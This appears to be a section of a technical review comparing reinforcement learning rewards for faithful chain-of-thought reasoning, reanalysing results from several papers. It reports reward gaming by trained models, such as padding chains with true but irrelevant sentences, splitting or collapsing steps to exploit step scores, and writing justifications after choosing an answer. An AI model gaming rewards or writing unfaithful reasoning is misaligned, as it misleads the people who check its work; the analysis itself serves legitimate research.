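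Full FSPO did best throughout training on both MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and HaluEval-QA. Li and Ng show the comparison as curves and don't state the final scores of the two simpler versions. Papernotes' *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, a third-party summary of the paper, gives these figures:

| Reward | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| Answer plus average sentence score | 72.0 | 74.8 |
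| Full FSPO | 83.0 | 75.5 |

Only the bottom row matches scores that Li and Ng print, so the scores in the other four rows may be estimates from the curves. The summary is also wrong that FSPO raised a distilled model's TruthfulQA score from 6.9% to 58.4%. Li and Ng started from a different model, which scored 38.2%.

If the figures are roughly right, the pooled score accounted for about 10 of the 21 points that FSPO gained over answer-only training on HaluEval-QA. The gaps on MATH-500 are three or four problems each, which is too few to support a conclusion.

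The figures would also imply that answer-only training reduced hallucination on this benchmark, since the untrained model scored 48.0%. That fits poorly with Li and Ng's claim that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes hallucination significantly more common. Part of the gain may have come simply from the model learning to give a usable answer, since its starting score was below chance.

HaluEval-QA tests only answers, so it can't show how pooling affected the reasoning steps. Li and Ng tracked the factuality of the steps for full FSPO and answer-only GRPO, but not for the purely pooled version. FSPO's steps scored significantly higher than GRPO's, and its responses were about as long, so the higher score wasn't simply a result of writing more.

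### FSPO in small reasoning models

Nie and colleagues trained their three small models with FSPO as a baseline for their own method, using the same training questions, passages and number of rollouts as for answer-only GRPO. The figures are averages over their five test sets.

| Model | Faithful answers before | Faithful answers after FSPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
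| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.20% | 69.50% | 44.87 | 54.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.32% | 81.69% | 60.21 | 61.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.12% | 90.18% | 69.25 | 69.45 |

FSPO made the first model's answers somewhat more faithful but barely changed those of the other two models, which gained 0.37 and 0.06 points. Both gains are well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

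Under FSPO, Qwen3-1.7B avoided the eight-point fall in faithfulness that answer-only GRPO caused. But FSPO hardly changed this model. Its accuracy stayed within 2.6 points of the starting value on every test set, and its faithfulness within one point. Training that has so little effect is also unlikely to do damage, so this result doesn't show that the sentence scores protected the model.

The results on the adversarial questions fit that explanation. FSPO raised the share of faithful answers from 40.52% to 44.45% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 52.25% to 54.26% for Qwen3-1.7B. These gains are about a third and a fifth, respectively, of those from answer-only GRPO. Nie and colleagues selected questions that the untrained models got wrong, so a model that stays close to its starting point will tend to keep failing them.

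FSPO also raised HaluEval-QA scores much less here than in Li and Ng's experiments. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.90% to 48.92%, a slightly smaller gain than with answer-only GRPO, whereas Li and Ng reported a rise from 48.0% to 83.0% for their model.

The training data may explain part of the difference. Li and Ng found that HaluEval-QA scores improved with up to 2,000 Wikipedia questions, but that 4,000 or 8,000 gave mediocre results. Nie and colleagues used 8,000 and included no mathematics. Their models were also smaller and already trained to reason at length, and they ran FSPO with their own method's settings instead of tuning it separately.

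Nie and colleagues don't report any measurements of chains of thought from models trained with FSPO, even in their appendices. Their training curves and sentence counts cover only the untrained models, answer-only GRPO and their own FaithRL. They therefore don't test whether FSPO, which they cite as coarse, reinforces unfaithful steps.

### Training on the share of faithful steps

Pham and colleagues test pooling most directly, because their reward has no reversals or other step-level credit. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions from the four datasets behind GRACE. One version of each model was rewarded for its answer's word overlap with the reference. The other version's reward also included the share of its steps that a judge labelled faithful. Both versions lost a point if the response lacked numbered steps or a final answer.

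The judge, a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on GRACE's training set, had an F1 score of 68.6 on the human-labelled test set. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, then measured the share of faithful steps in the trained models' chains. Accuracy is the word-overlap score.

| Model and reward | Accuracy, logic | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
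| 1.7B, untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B, answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, answer plus pooled score | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B, untrained | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, answer plus pooled score | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B, untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
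| 8B, answer plus pooled score | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

In the smallest model, answer-only training more than doubled accuracy on the Wikipedia questions while making the steps less faithful. This is better evidence of harm from answer-only rewards than the NewsQA curve, because the share of faithful steps doesn't automatically fall when chains get longer. But the harm isn't consistent across models, since faithfulness fell less in the 8-billion-parameter model and rose slightly in the 4-billion-parameter model.

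With the pooled score added, every model wrote a larger share of faithful steps than before training or after answer-only training. Accuracy was higher too. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of faithful steps was 11.0 points above the answer-only result according to the Qwen judge and 9.3 points according to the Gemma judge. The differences were only 1.0 and 0.6 points at 4 billion parameters, and 3.0 and 2.3 points at 8 billion.

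Pham and colleagues give no error bars, and the smallest differences could easily be due to chance. If they graded about as many steps as the GRACE test set contains (2,044), the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 1.3 points, before counting variation between training runs. Agreement between the judges doesn't reduce this error if they graded the same chains. The description of the training setup mentions only the two smaller models, so it's unclear whether the 8-billion-parameter model had the same settings.

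The large gain in the smallest model is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may overstate the improvement in reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model helped label the data that Pham and colleagues used to train the reward judge. The trained models may partly have learned to write steps that these judges accept. Human labels for a sample of the new chains would test this, but Pham and colleagues used human labels only for GRACE.

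Another possibility is that the model padded its chains with supported steps, because success is measured by the same share of faithful steps that it was trained to raise. Suppose the answer-only model writes four steps per chain, the median for Wikipedia questions in GRACE. At 63.6% faithful, about 1.5 of those steps are unfaithful. A model that kept all its errors and added 1.7 supported steps per chain would reach 74.6%. Pham and colleagues don't report how many steps the trained models wrote, so we can't tell whether training on the pooled score removed unfaithful steps or just added faithful ones. The higher accuracy makes pure padding less likely, but restating facts from the documents might help a small model find the answer.

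### Why pooling might have worked here

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer score rose at the same rate under both rewards for about the first 400 of 2,000 training steps. It then levelled off at 0.62 to 0.64 with the answer-only reward and reached 0.65 to 0.66 with the pooled score. The pooled score still ranks whole rollouts when their answers score the same, which better explains the later gain than the continuing signal on individual reasoning steps that Pham and colleagues propose. Their reward gives every reasoning step in a rollout the same signal.

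The curves also suggest that the pooled score didn't slow early learning. It could have, because it reduces the reward for rollouts that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and Ding and colleagues found that such rollouts help models improve quickly at the start of training.

The short chains in this experiment also favour pooling. In a chain of four or five steps, one unfaithful step lowers Pham and colleagues' reward by 0.20 to 0.25, which is substantial compared with the maximum of 1 for the answer. Nie and colleagues' models averaged roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per sample during answer-only training, or about 40 to 70 sentences at 25 tokens each. One unfaithful sentence in a chain that long would lower the same reward by only 0.014 to 0.025. The success with short, numbered steps therefore may not carry over to models that reason at length. FSPO's modest results in those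 models don't show whether it does, because FSPO also reverses advantages.

### Does a pooled score reinforce unfaithful steps?

A pooled score can reinforce bad steps in successful chains in individual updates, as rollout A shows, and in that sense Nie and colleagues are right. But the available evidence suggests that this effect doesn't dominate over a whole training run. If it did, the share of faithful steps should have fallen, but it ended up higher than it started in all three of Pham and colleagues' models.

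Pham and colleagues average over all chains, so their results don't directly test what Nie and colleagues claim about chains with right answers. The average can rise while chains with right answers become less faithful. Suppose that half the answers are right before training, and that 80% of steps are faithful in chains with right answers and 60% in the others, for an average of 70%. If training raises accuracy to 60% and changes those two shares to 78% and 68%, the average rises to 74%.

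The difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap in faithfulness between the two rewards in the smallest model, because accuracy differs by only 1.0 to 2.5 points and the share of faithful steps differs by about ten points. Still, reporting faithfulness separately for chains with right and wrong answers would show whether training with a pooled score leaves unfaithful steps in chains that reach the right answer.

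The results also don't show that pooling is as good as step-level credit. Pham and colleagues didn't train a version in which the same judge's labels produced different advantages for different steps. Li and Ng compared both kinds of credit, and full FSPO did better than the pooled version, but they tested only answers. A pooled score might reduce unfaithful steps but still leave many that step-level credit would remove.

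### A single grade for the reasoning

A judge could also read the whole chain and give it one grade without scoring individual steps. We can't infer how well this would work from the results for pooled scores, because a holistic grade need not weigh every step equally. A good judge could give a low grade to a long chain whose conclusion depends on one invented fact, and a high grade to one with a harmless slip in an aside. An average would penalize both errors equally. A careless judge might miss the invented fact because the rest of the chain reads well, and then the reward would be no better than one based on the answer alone. Even with an accurate grade, GRPO would reinforce or discourage every step in the chain equally.

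Li and Ng, Nie and colleagues, and Pham and colleagues did not train a model on a single pooled score for the whole chain. Chen and colleagues used a similar all-or-nothing factuality reward, but they applied it to whole responses and measured the factual claims in those responses, not the steps of a chain of thought. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that online reinforcement learning reduced hallucination rates by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks of long answers. Those rates measure only the answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more faithful.

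## Does rewarding each step separately solve the problem?

Rewarding each step separately can keep training from reinforcing a false step in a successful chain, if the judge recognizes that the step is false. Two different methods from February 2026, both called FaithRL, take this approach, and both increased the share of supported steps that models wrote. But the results were mixed when the two teams tested the step-level parts of their methods alone. Step rewards also taught models to write true sentences that add nothing to the reasoning.

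### Restarting a chain at its first unfaithful sentence

Nie and colleagues begin with eight rollouts per question. HHEM-2.1, a classifier, checks each sentence of each chain against the passage. When it flags a sentence, the model writes a new continuation from the sentences before it, and both versions go into the group. If a chain has no flagged sentence, the model writes a second one from the beginning, so every question ends up with 16 rollouts.

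Suppose that the false step in rollout A of the earlier example is its fourth. The new version then shares A's first three steps and differs only after that. If $R$ is A's reward and $R'$ is the reward of the new version, Nie and colleagues argue that the shared steps in effect receive the average of the two, while the rest of A receives

$$-\frac{R' - R}{2}$$

and the new continuation receives the same amount with a plus sign. With average sentence rewards of 0.8 for A and 1.0 for a flawless new version, the two endings get −0.1 and +0.1. That pushes against everything A wrote after the cut, including its six remaining sound steps.

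A separate reward for each sentence then distinguishes those sound steps from the false one. If the answer is right, a faithful sentence gets +1 and an unfaithful one gets −1. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1. The advantage of a token is its reward minus the average over all tokens in the group. Because −1 is the lowest reward, a sentence flagged as unfaithful can never get a positive advantage, however good the rest of its chain is. In the version of GRPO that adds up the rewards of all later steps, good later steps can give it a positive advantage.

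### Filtering the advantage by required evidence

Gui and colleagues use a narrower standard than whether the documents support a step. They trained on MuSiQue, a dataset that breaks each question into simpler ones. A language model turned each breakdown into a short list of facts needed for the answer. For a question about when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, the facts are that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991.

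A verifier, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compares each sentence of the chain with this list of facts. A sentence scores 1 if it contains meaningful reasoning that the facts support, and 0 otherwise. Plans and restatements score 0.

Training first computes one advantage $A$ for the rollout from its answer, then multiplies it for each sentence by a factor that depends on the sentence's score $V$:

$$M = \begin{cases} V + \alpha(1 - V) & \text{if } A > 0 \\ (1 - V) + \alpha V & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

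In a good rollout, supported sentences receive the full advantage and unsupported ones receive only a fraction $\alpha$ of it. In a bad rollout, unsupported sentences receive the full penalty and supported ones receive only a fraction $\alpha$ of it. Gui and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 0$.

The table applies both methods to the four rollouts from earlier. It assumes that the judges make no mistakes, that they count neutral sentences as unfaithful, and that every entailed sentence belongs to the required evidence. It leaves out resampling and the penalties for repetition.

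| Steps | Answer only | FaithRL, Nie and colleagues | FaithRL, Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the false step | +1.00 | −0.65 | 0 |
| A: nine supported steps | +1.00 | +1.35 | +1.00 |
| B: four supported steps | +1.00 | +1.35 | +1.00 |
| B: six neutral steps | +1.00 | −0.65 | 0 |
| C: ten supported steps, wrong answer | −1.00 | −0.65 | 0 |
| D: five supported steps, wrong answer | −1.00 | −0.65 | 0 |
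| D: five contradicted steps | −1.00 | −0.65 | −1.00 |

Both methods reduce the reward for A's false step, but only FSPO, the method by Nie and colleagues, penalizes it. The rule used by Gui and colleagues lowers the step's reward to 0 at $\alpha = 0$ and to +0.50 at $\alpha = 0.5$, but never makes it negative. FSPO reverses the advantage of contradicted sentences, so it would give the step −1.12.

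Giving the false step zero credit can still make it rarer. If another rollout has a sound sentence at the same point, reinforcing that sentence makes the false one less probable. The false step also gets no credit when the answer is right and the full penalty when it is wrong, so training pushes against it on average, even if it makes right answers more likely. This applies when the model recalls an answer and invents a justification for it, which is the case where answer-only training does the most harm.

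Withholding credit is also safer than a penalty if the verifier is unreliable. When the verifier wrongly flags a sound step in a good rollout, withholding credit removes the step's reward without training against it, while a penalty makes the step less likely.

The methods differ most when the answer is wrong. Nie and colleagues penalize C's ten supported steps as much as A's false step, while Gui and colleagues do not penalize the supported steps.

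### Results for the reasoning steps

Nie and colleagues found a smaller share of unfaithful sentences in NewsQA chains after training. In chains with right answers, the share fell from 21.03% to 7.52% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 8.26% to 5.40% for Qwen3-1.7B. In chains with wrong answers, it fell from 40.64% to 13.87% for the DeepSeek model and from 19.72% to 11.48% for Qwen3-1.7B. On the key reasoning path alone, the rates for right answers after training were 5.04% for the DeepSeek model and 4.86% for Qwen3-1.7B.

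These are large drops, and the judge that measured them, Qwen3-32B, was not used in training. But without the same counts for GRPO or FSPO, they don't show how much of the improvement depends on step-level credit. Reinforcement learning with a pooled score might have produced some of it too.

On NewsQA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a larger share of fully faithful chains with FaithRL than with GRPO throughout training. But chain length affects this comparison too, since training samples for this model averaged 337 tokens with FaithRL and 1,027 with GRPO. At 25 tokens per sentence, that is about 13 and 41 sentences. If 7.52% of sentences were unfaithful under both methods, independently of one another, 36% of the shorter chains would be fully faithful, compared with 4% of the longer ones.

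Gui and colleagues compare their method with GRPO at the level of individual steps. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MuSiQue, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while answer-only training produced no meaningful improvement. Some of this rise may come from omitting plans and restatements, which count as unsupported. A model that omits them scores higher even if it makes just as many false claims. In the examples the paper discusses, the GRPO model used about twice as many steps, many of them redundant.

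Their test on mathematics comes closest to the original worry about right answers. They had the models trained on MuSiQue solve problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH500, then compared each step with a reference solution. In right answers on GSM8K, 79.5% of the steps matched the reference after FaithRL and 72.7% after GRPO. On MATH500 the figures were 64.2% and 55.0%. The paper's main text describes a bigger rise on GSM8K, from 52.3% to 68.3%, but those percentages are matching steps in right answers as a share of all steps in all answers, so they also rise when the model gets more answers right.

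The smaller gains of 6.8 and 9.2 points are still good evidence because the FaithRL model answered more questions correctly. Its set of right answers therefore probably included harder questions, which should have lowered its share. However, the standard can count a valid step as unfaithful if the reference solution doesn't use it, which gives an advantage to models that stay close to textbook solutions.

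### Results for the answers

The next table gives the answer results of Nie and colleagues, averaged over their five test sets. The differences are in points.

| Model | Faithful answers | Against GRPO | Against FSPO | Accuracy | Against GRPO | Against FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.77% | +2.48 | +10.27 | 62.28 | +23.57 | +8.11 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.54% | +3.54 | +1.85 | 65.08 | +1.35 | +3.54 |
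| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.46% | +9.66 | +1.28 | 73.69 | +3.79 | +4.24 |

The paper's reported gains over the best baseline, 7.29% in accuracy and 1.73% in faithfulness, appear to be relative changes. In percentage points, the average gains over the best competing method for each model are about 4.4 in accuracy and 1.3 in faithfulness. For Qwen3-1.7B, the closest competitor on faithfulness was training the model to imitate a larger one, which is not a reinforcement learning method. It reached 91.25%, 0.21 points behind the paper's method and well within the variation between runs.

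FaithRL's lead over GRPO was clearer on the adversarial questions. After FaithRL training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave faithful answers to 65.54% of them, 12.60 percentage points more than after GRPO. Qwen3-1.7B gave faithful answers to 68.10%, an increase of 5.94 points over GRPO.

Gui and colleagues tested on three datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that lack a needed document, for which the correct response is "I don't know". They call any wrong answer a hallucination, so their hallucination rate does not measure false steps. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct responses rose from 80.7% after GRPO to 84.3% after FaithRL, and wrong ones fell from 16.1% to 9.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrong responses fell from 14.4% to 7.3%, but correct ones also fell slightly, from 82.8% to 82.4%.

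Wrong answers fell partly because the model refused more often. On the answerable MuSiQue questions, the Qwen model trained with FaithRL was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 23.5% after GRPO. But it was also right less often (54.2% against 65.9%) and declined to answer about 37% of the time, compared with about 11%. Giving fewer right answers to avoid wrong ones may be worthwhile in medicine or law, but it isn't the same as reasoning better.

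### Which part of each method does the work?

Nie and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.20% | 44.87 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 77.29% | 38.71 |
| Full FaithRL | 79.77% | 62.28 |
| Without resampling | 67.19% | 54.31 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 74.09% | 54.65 |
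| Without the redundancy penalty | 77.88% | 61.12 |

Without resampling, the sentence rewards left answers barely more faithful than before training and about ten points less faithful than plain GRPO did. The paper gives the loss as 15.77%, which is again a relative figure and equals 12.58 points. Accuracy was much higher than with GRPO, so the sentence rewards weren't useless, but they didn't produce the faithfulness they were designed for.

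The number of rollouts doesn't explain the difference. In another run, the only chains added were those resampled where the judge had flagged a sentence. In the full method, the judge triggered resampling for about 17% of this model's rollouts. At that rate, the run would have added only one or two chains to the initial eight per question, yet 77.41% of its answers were faithful.

Resampling may help because it compares two continuations from the same point. In ordinary GRPO, a rollout that does well may differ from the others in many ways, while a resampled pair differs only in the text after the cut. The new continuation got a higher reward than the old one in 83% of cases for this model and 66% for Qwen3-1.7B. Some of that improvement would happen by chance, because the method only resamples chains that the judge has already marked down. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% of the new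 continuations still contained an unfaithful sentence.

Nie and colleagues never combined resampling with a reward for the answer alone, so their results don't show whether the sentence rewards add any benefit beyond resampling.

The comparison with GRPO has a similar gap, because FaithRL penalized repeated phrases and the GRPO baseline did not. Removing this penalty lowered FaithRL's faithfulness by 5.68 points and its accuracy by 7.63, which left its answers less faithful than those of plain GRPO. Adding the penalty to GRPO might therefore have narrowed the difference without any judgement of the steps. FaithRL also raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 71.80 to 78.40 without training on mathematics, while GRPO left the score unchanged. Shorter, less repetitive chains would be a natural explanation for the gain.

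Gui and colleagues more cleanly separated the two parts of their method, the step filter and a changed reward for the answer. A right answer gets a reward equal to the rate at which the untrained model answered wrongly, a wrong answer gets a penalty equal to the rate at which it answered correctly, and refusing an answerable question gets zero. The untrained Qwen model got 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong on MuSiQue. At those rates, guessing on an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess has more than a 78% chance of being right.

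| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Answer-only GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the new answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| With the step filter only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| With both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The new answer reward alone accounts for 5.6 points of the 7.1-point fall in wrong answers. The step filter alone cut wrong answers by 2.4 points but also lowered right answers by 5.0. Adding the filter to the new answer reward raised right answers by 2.6 points and cut wrong ones by another 1.5. So step-level credit helped modestly here, and only when combined with a reward that made refusing worthwhile. The paper doesn't report the share of supported steps for either change alone.

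Gui and colleagues' method also depends on having a list of the required evidence in advance. MuSiQue supplies one, but most training questions come without it, which they name as a limitation. They also assume that each question has only one set of necessary facts, so a chain that takes a different valid route could lose credit for sound steps.

A model can also collect all the right facts and still combine them wrongly. In a check on about 40,000 questions, the untrained Qwen model used every required fact in 10,288 chains but answered correctly in only 72.9% of them. After training with FaithRL, this share rose to 91.2%. A reward for individual steps therefore can't replace the reward for the answer.

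### True sentences that add nothing

A step can be true and supported without helping to answer the question. In the magazine example, the note on Arthur's Magazine also includes its location, Philadelphia. A sentence that repeats this is faithful, so Nie and colleagues' method gives it a sentence reward of +1, the same as a sentence with the start date, which the answer needs. When sentences are rewarded separately, each extra supported sentence can earn its own reward, whereas adding one to a chain whose sentences are all supported would not raise a pooled average.

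Their model learned to exploit this. In one training example, the question asks which film's director was born earlier, *Wild City*'s or *Codine*'s. The chain repeatedly states that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and Ringo Lam directed *Wild City*, and that this "aligns with" the information provided. It includes both birth dates once, but labels Colpi's as the start of his active years and never compares the two.

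Nie and colleagues responded with a redundancy penalty. For each faithful sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the two mean nearly the same thing, the reward falls by 0.2, and by another 0.2 each time the chain repeats that earlier sentence, so the fifth repetition gets no reward. Redundancy alone can't push the reward below zero, so a redundant faithful sentence still gets a higher reward than an unfaithful one. But training will discourage a sentence that gets no reward if the group's average reward is above zero.

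This catches restatements but not irrelevant statements. The sentence about Philadelphia would pass if the chain stated it only once. Gui and colleagues make the same objection to earlier methods that reward factual steps, including FSPO. They say these methods can produce chains of correct statements that never form a valid deduction. Their verifier would give the Philadelphia sentence 0 because the answer doesn't require it. This solves the problem only for questions where someone has already worked out what the answer requires.

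Similar behaviour appears in mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on step scores added many correct but unnecessary steps, or used extremely few, without answering better. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that when the reward included the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many small ones. When the method divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step to earn the full amount. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that ended up writing one reasoning step and stopping, or giving a trivial response with no steps.

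Splitting a solution into steps can also make the judge ineffective. Rahman and colleagues found that as solutions grew longer, their judge marked few steps as incorrect, so a method that relied on those marks had almost nothing to correct.

Rewarding good habits can even make a model worse at the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model that edits videos with software tools and earns step rewards for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After 30 updates, the step rewards were still rising while the reward for the finished video fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Phasing out the step rewards between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem, but the final score was 0.568, barely above the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

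*Reward Granularity in RLVR* found that accuracy and sound reasoning diverged in a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on school arithmetic. Its "process reward" is the share of steps that match the reference calculation, minus a penalty for very long chains. This pools the steps into one score and gives every token the same advantage, so the study doesn't test step-level credit. It does show what can happen when training rewards the steps and ignores the answer.

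| Reward | Accuracy | Valid chains | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 |

A valid chain here is one without contradictions, invalid operations or unsupported jumps. Training on steps alone produced the most accurate model but the fewest valid chains. Its chains were also the longest relative to the reference solutions, and they often contradicted themselves. According to the study's abstract, these chains had higher step validity and were closer in length to the reference, but its table shows the opposite.

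The accuracy figures come from 1,319 questions, but the other two columns come from only 45, and from a single training run for each reward. The validity scores correspond to 25, 10, 18 and 27 valid chains. The gap between 10 and 27 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, although another training run might give a different result. The mixture produced only two more valid chains than the untrained model. The evidence that rewarding only the steps can damage the reasoning as a whole is therefore stronger than the evidence that a mixture improves it.

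### Step credit against a single verdict

Rahman and colleagues ran an experiment in mathematics that, unlike the previous ones, held the judge constant and changed only how its verdicts were applied to the steps. They trained a judge to explain and label every step and then give a verdict on the whole solution, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B in four ways.

The first method gave all tokens the same advantage, based on the final verdict. The second added the share of correct steps to that verdict. In the third, each step's advantage combined the verdict with the rewards for that step and all later ones. The fourth set a step's advantage to zero if its label did not match the result for the whole chain, which is nearly the rule that Gui and colleagues use at $\alpha = 0$.

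The fourth method did best, with an average accuracy of 44.0% on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, compared with 41.13% for the single verdict and 41.19% for the summed step rewards. Adding the share of correct steps gave the worst result, because the model learned to split its steps.

Filtering by step narrowly beat a single verdict from the same judge. Each AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth about 1.1 points of the three-test average, and the lead is fewer than three problems. The single-verdict method's scores in the paper's main table average 45.1% on the same tests, higher than the step filter's 44.0%. The two evaluations evidently differed in some way, and that difference could erase so small a lead. Both measured only accuracy, so the filter's effect on false steps in solutions that reach the right answer is unknown.

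The weak result for summed step rewards may be due to the difficulty of comparing steps from different solutions. GRPO works because all its rollouts answer the same question, but the third step of one solution may have nothing to do with the third step of another. Rahman and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. A filter avoids it by comparing whole chains and using the labels only to decide which steps share in the result. The medical method in *FaithMed* (2026) compares each step only with steps that the model took with similar evidence in view. Nie and colleagues make the comparison even closer by resampling from a shared prefix, so that both continuations start from exactly the same text.

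Steps can also be credited without an outside judge or evidence. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained checks whether its other rollouts support or contradict each step, giving more weight to rollouts that got the answer right. This can catch a rollout that gives 1864 as the start date of Arthur's Magazine when most give 1844, but it fails when most rollouts misread the note in the same way, because the false date then looks consistent and the correct one looks wrong.

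The method then multiplies the step's advantage by a number between 0.8 and 1.2, so it never changes the advantage's sign. If the other rollouts disagreed only with A's false step and agreed equally with its other nine, that step's advantage would fall from +1.00 to +0.85. Removing the scaling and the limits made the corrections stronger, but training collapsed and the model's score on MATH-500 ended at 76.0, below its starting score of 78.0.

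On seven mathematics and hallucination benchmarks, the method beat the next best one by an average of 1.0 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. More than half of the largest gain came from solving two more problems on the 2025 AIME. Hu and colleagues also report fewer factual errors in the reasoning after training, but they looked for these errors only in chains with wrong answers. Their results therefore provide little evidence about false steps in chains with right answers.

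## Do supported steps show how the model reached its answer?

Suppose both start dates are in the magazine notes and the model copies them accurately, so every sentence in its chain is supported. A judge that checks the chain against the notes must give it the same score whether the model worked out its answer from those dates or chose the answer first and wrote the comparison of the dates afterwards. Using a more accurate judge or checking smaller steps wouldn't help, because the text is the same in both cases.

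A chain with a false step can also accurately show how the model reached its answer. For example, the model might misread 1844 as 1864 and then actually compare 1864 with 1989.

Telling these cases apart requires an intervention, such as changing 1844 to 1994 in the chain and checking whether the model, continuing from the edited chain, now picks First for Women. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a chain is consistent if its steps match the correct ones, but only an intervention can distinguish step-by-step reasoning from "skip-step" reasoning, in which the model computes the answer from the question without using the step it has just written.

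The training studies with documents didn't run such tests on their trained models. Nie and colleagues come closest, since they remove sentences to find a key reasoning path, but they use that path to choose which sentences to check. So the gains in supported steps from step rewards don't show whether the models used those steps to reach their answers.

### Does answer-only training make a model rely on its chain?

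In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues introduce two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain off after each token and makes the model answer early:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of the chain's $T$ tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 (with base-2 logarithms). If the answer is just as likely before the chain as after it, CIR is close to 0.

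The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can get the answer from the chain of thought. A program deletes the answer from the text, and GPT-4o-mini tries to recover it twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 if they don't.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic scoring. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. CIR didn't fall on the other 21 tasks, so the results support the title's cautious wording better than the claim that answer-only training generally weakens the link between chain and answer.

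Some of the chains became empty. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, Llama3.2-3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its own instructions.

A low CIR doesn't prove that the model had its answer before it started writing. CIR is an average over the chain, so a model that works out the answer in the first tenth and spends the rest checking it scores at most about 0.1, even if it couldn't have answered without that first tenth. A second experiment, in which Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly with no chain, is more convincing. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the direct version was about 5 points more accurate on average, so the model could learn those tasks without the chain. The version with reasoning was 18 points ahead on tasks where either measure had ended high.

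Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. The larger Qwen2.5-7B did better, and its SR generally rose during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse, ending with low scores on both measures for most tasks.

On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, answer-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The paper's example of this improvement is a problem about the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square with an area of 4.5, but the trained model describes it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) and gets 4.5 by taking half of 6 × 1.5.

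A step judge should fail that chain, but anyone who follows it arrives at the model's answer, which is all SR tests. The paper doesn't report CIR for this chain, so we can't tell whether the model used the triangle. Either way, a chain can become more informative about the answer even if its steps are false.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and trained the model to imitate chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. The table gives approximate values after the reinforcement learning that followed.

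| Example chains | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose as well, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The examples also teach a method for solving the task, which may be why the model began to depend on its chain.

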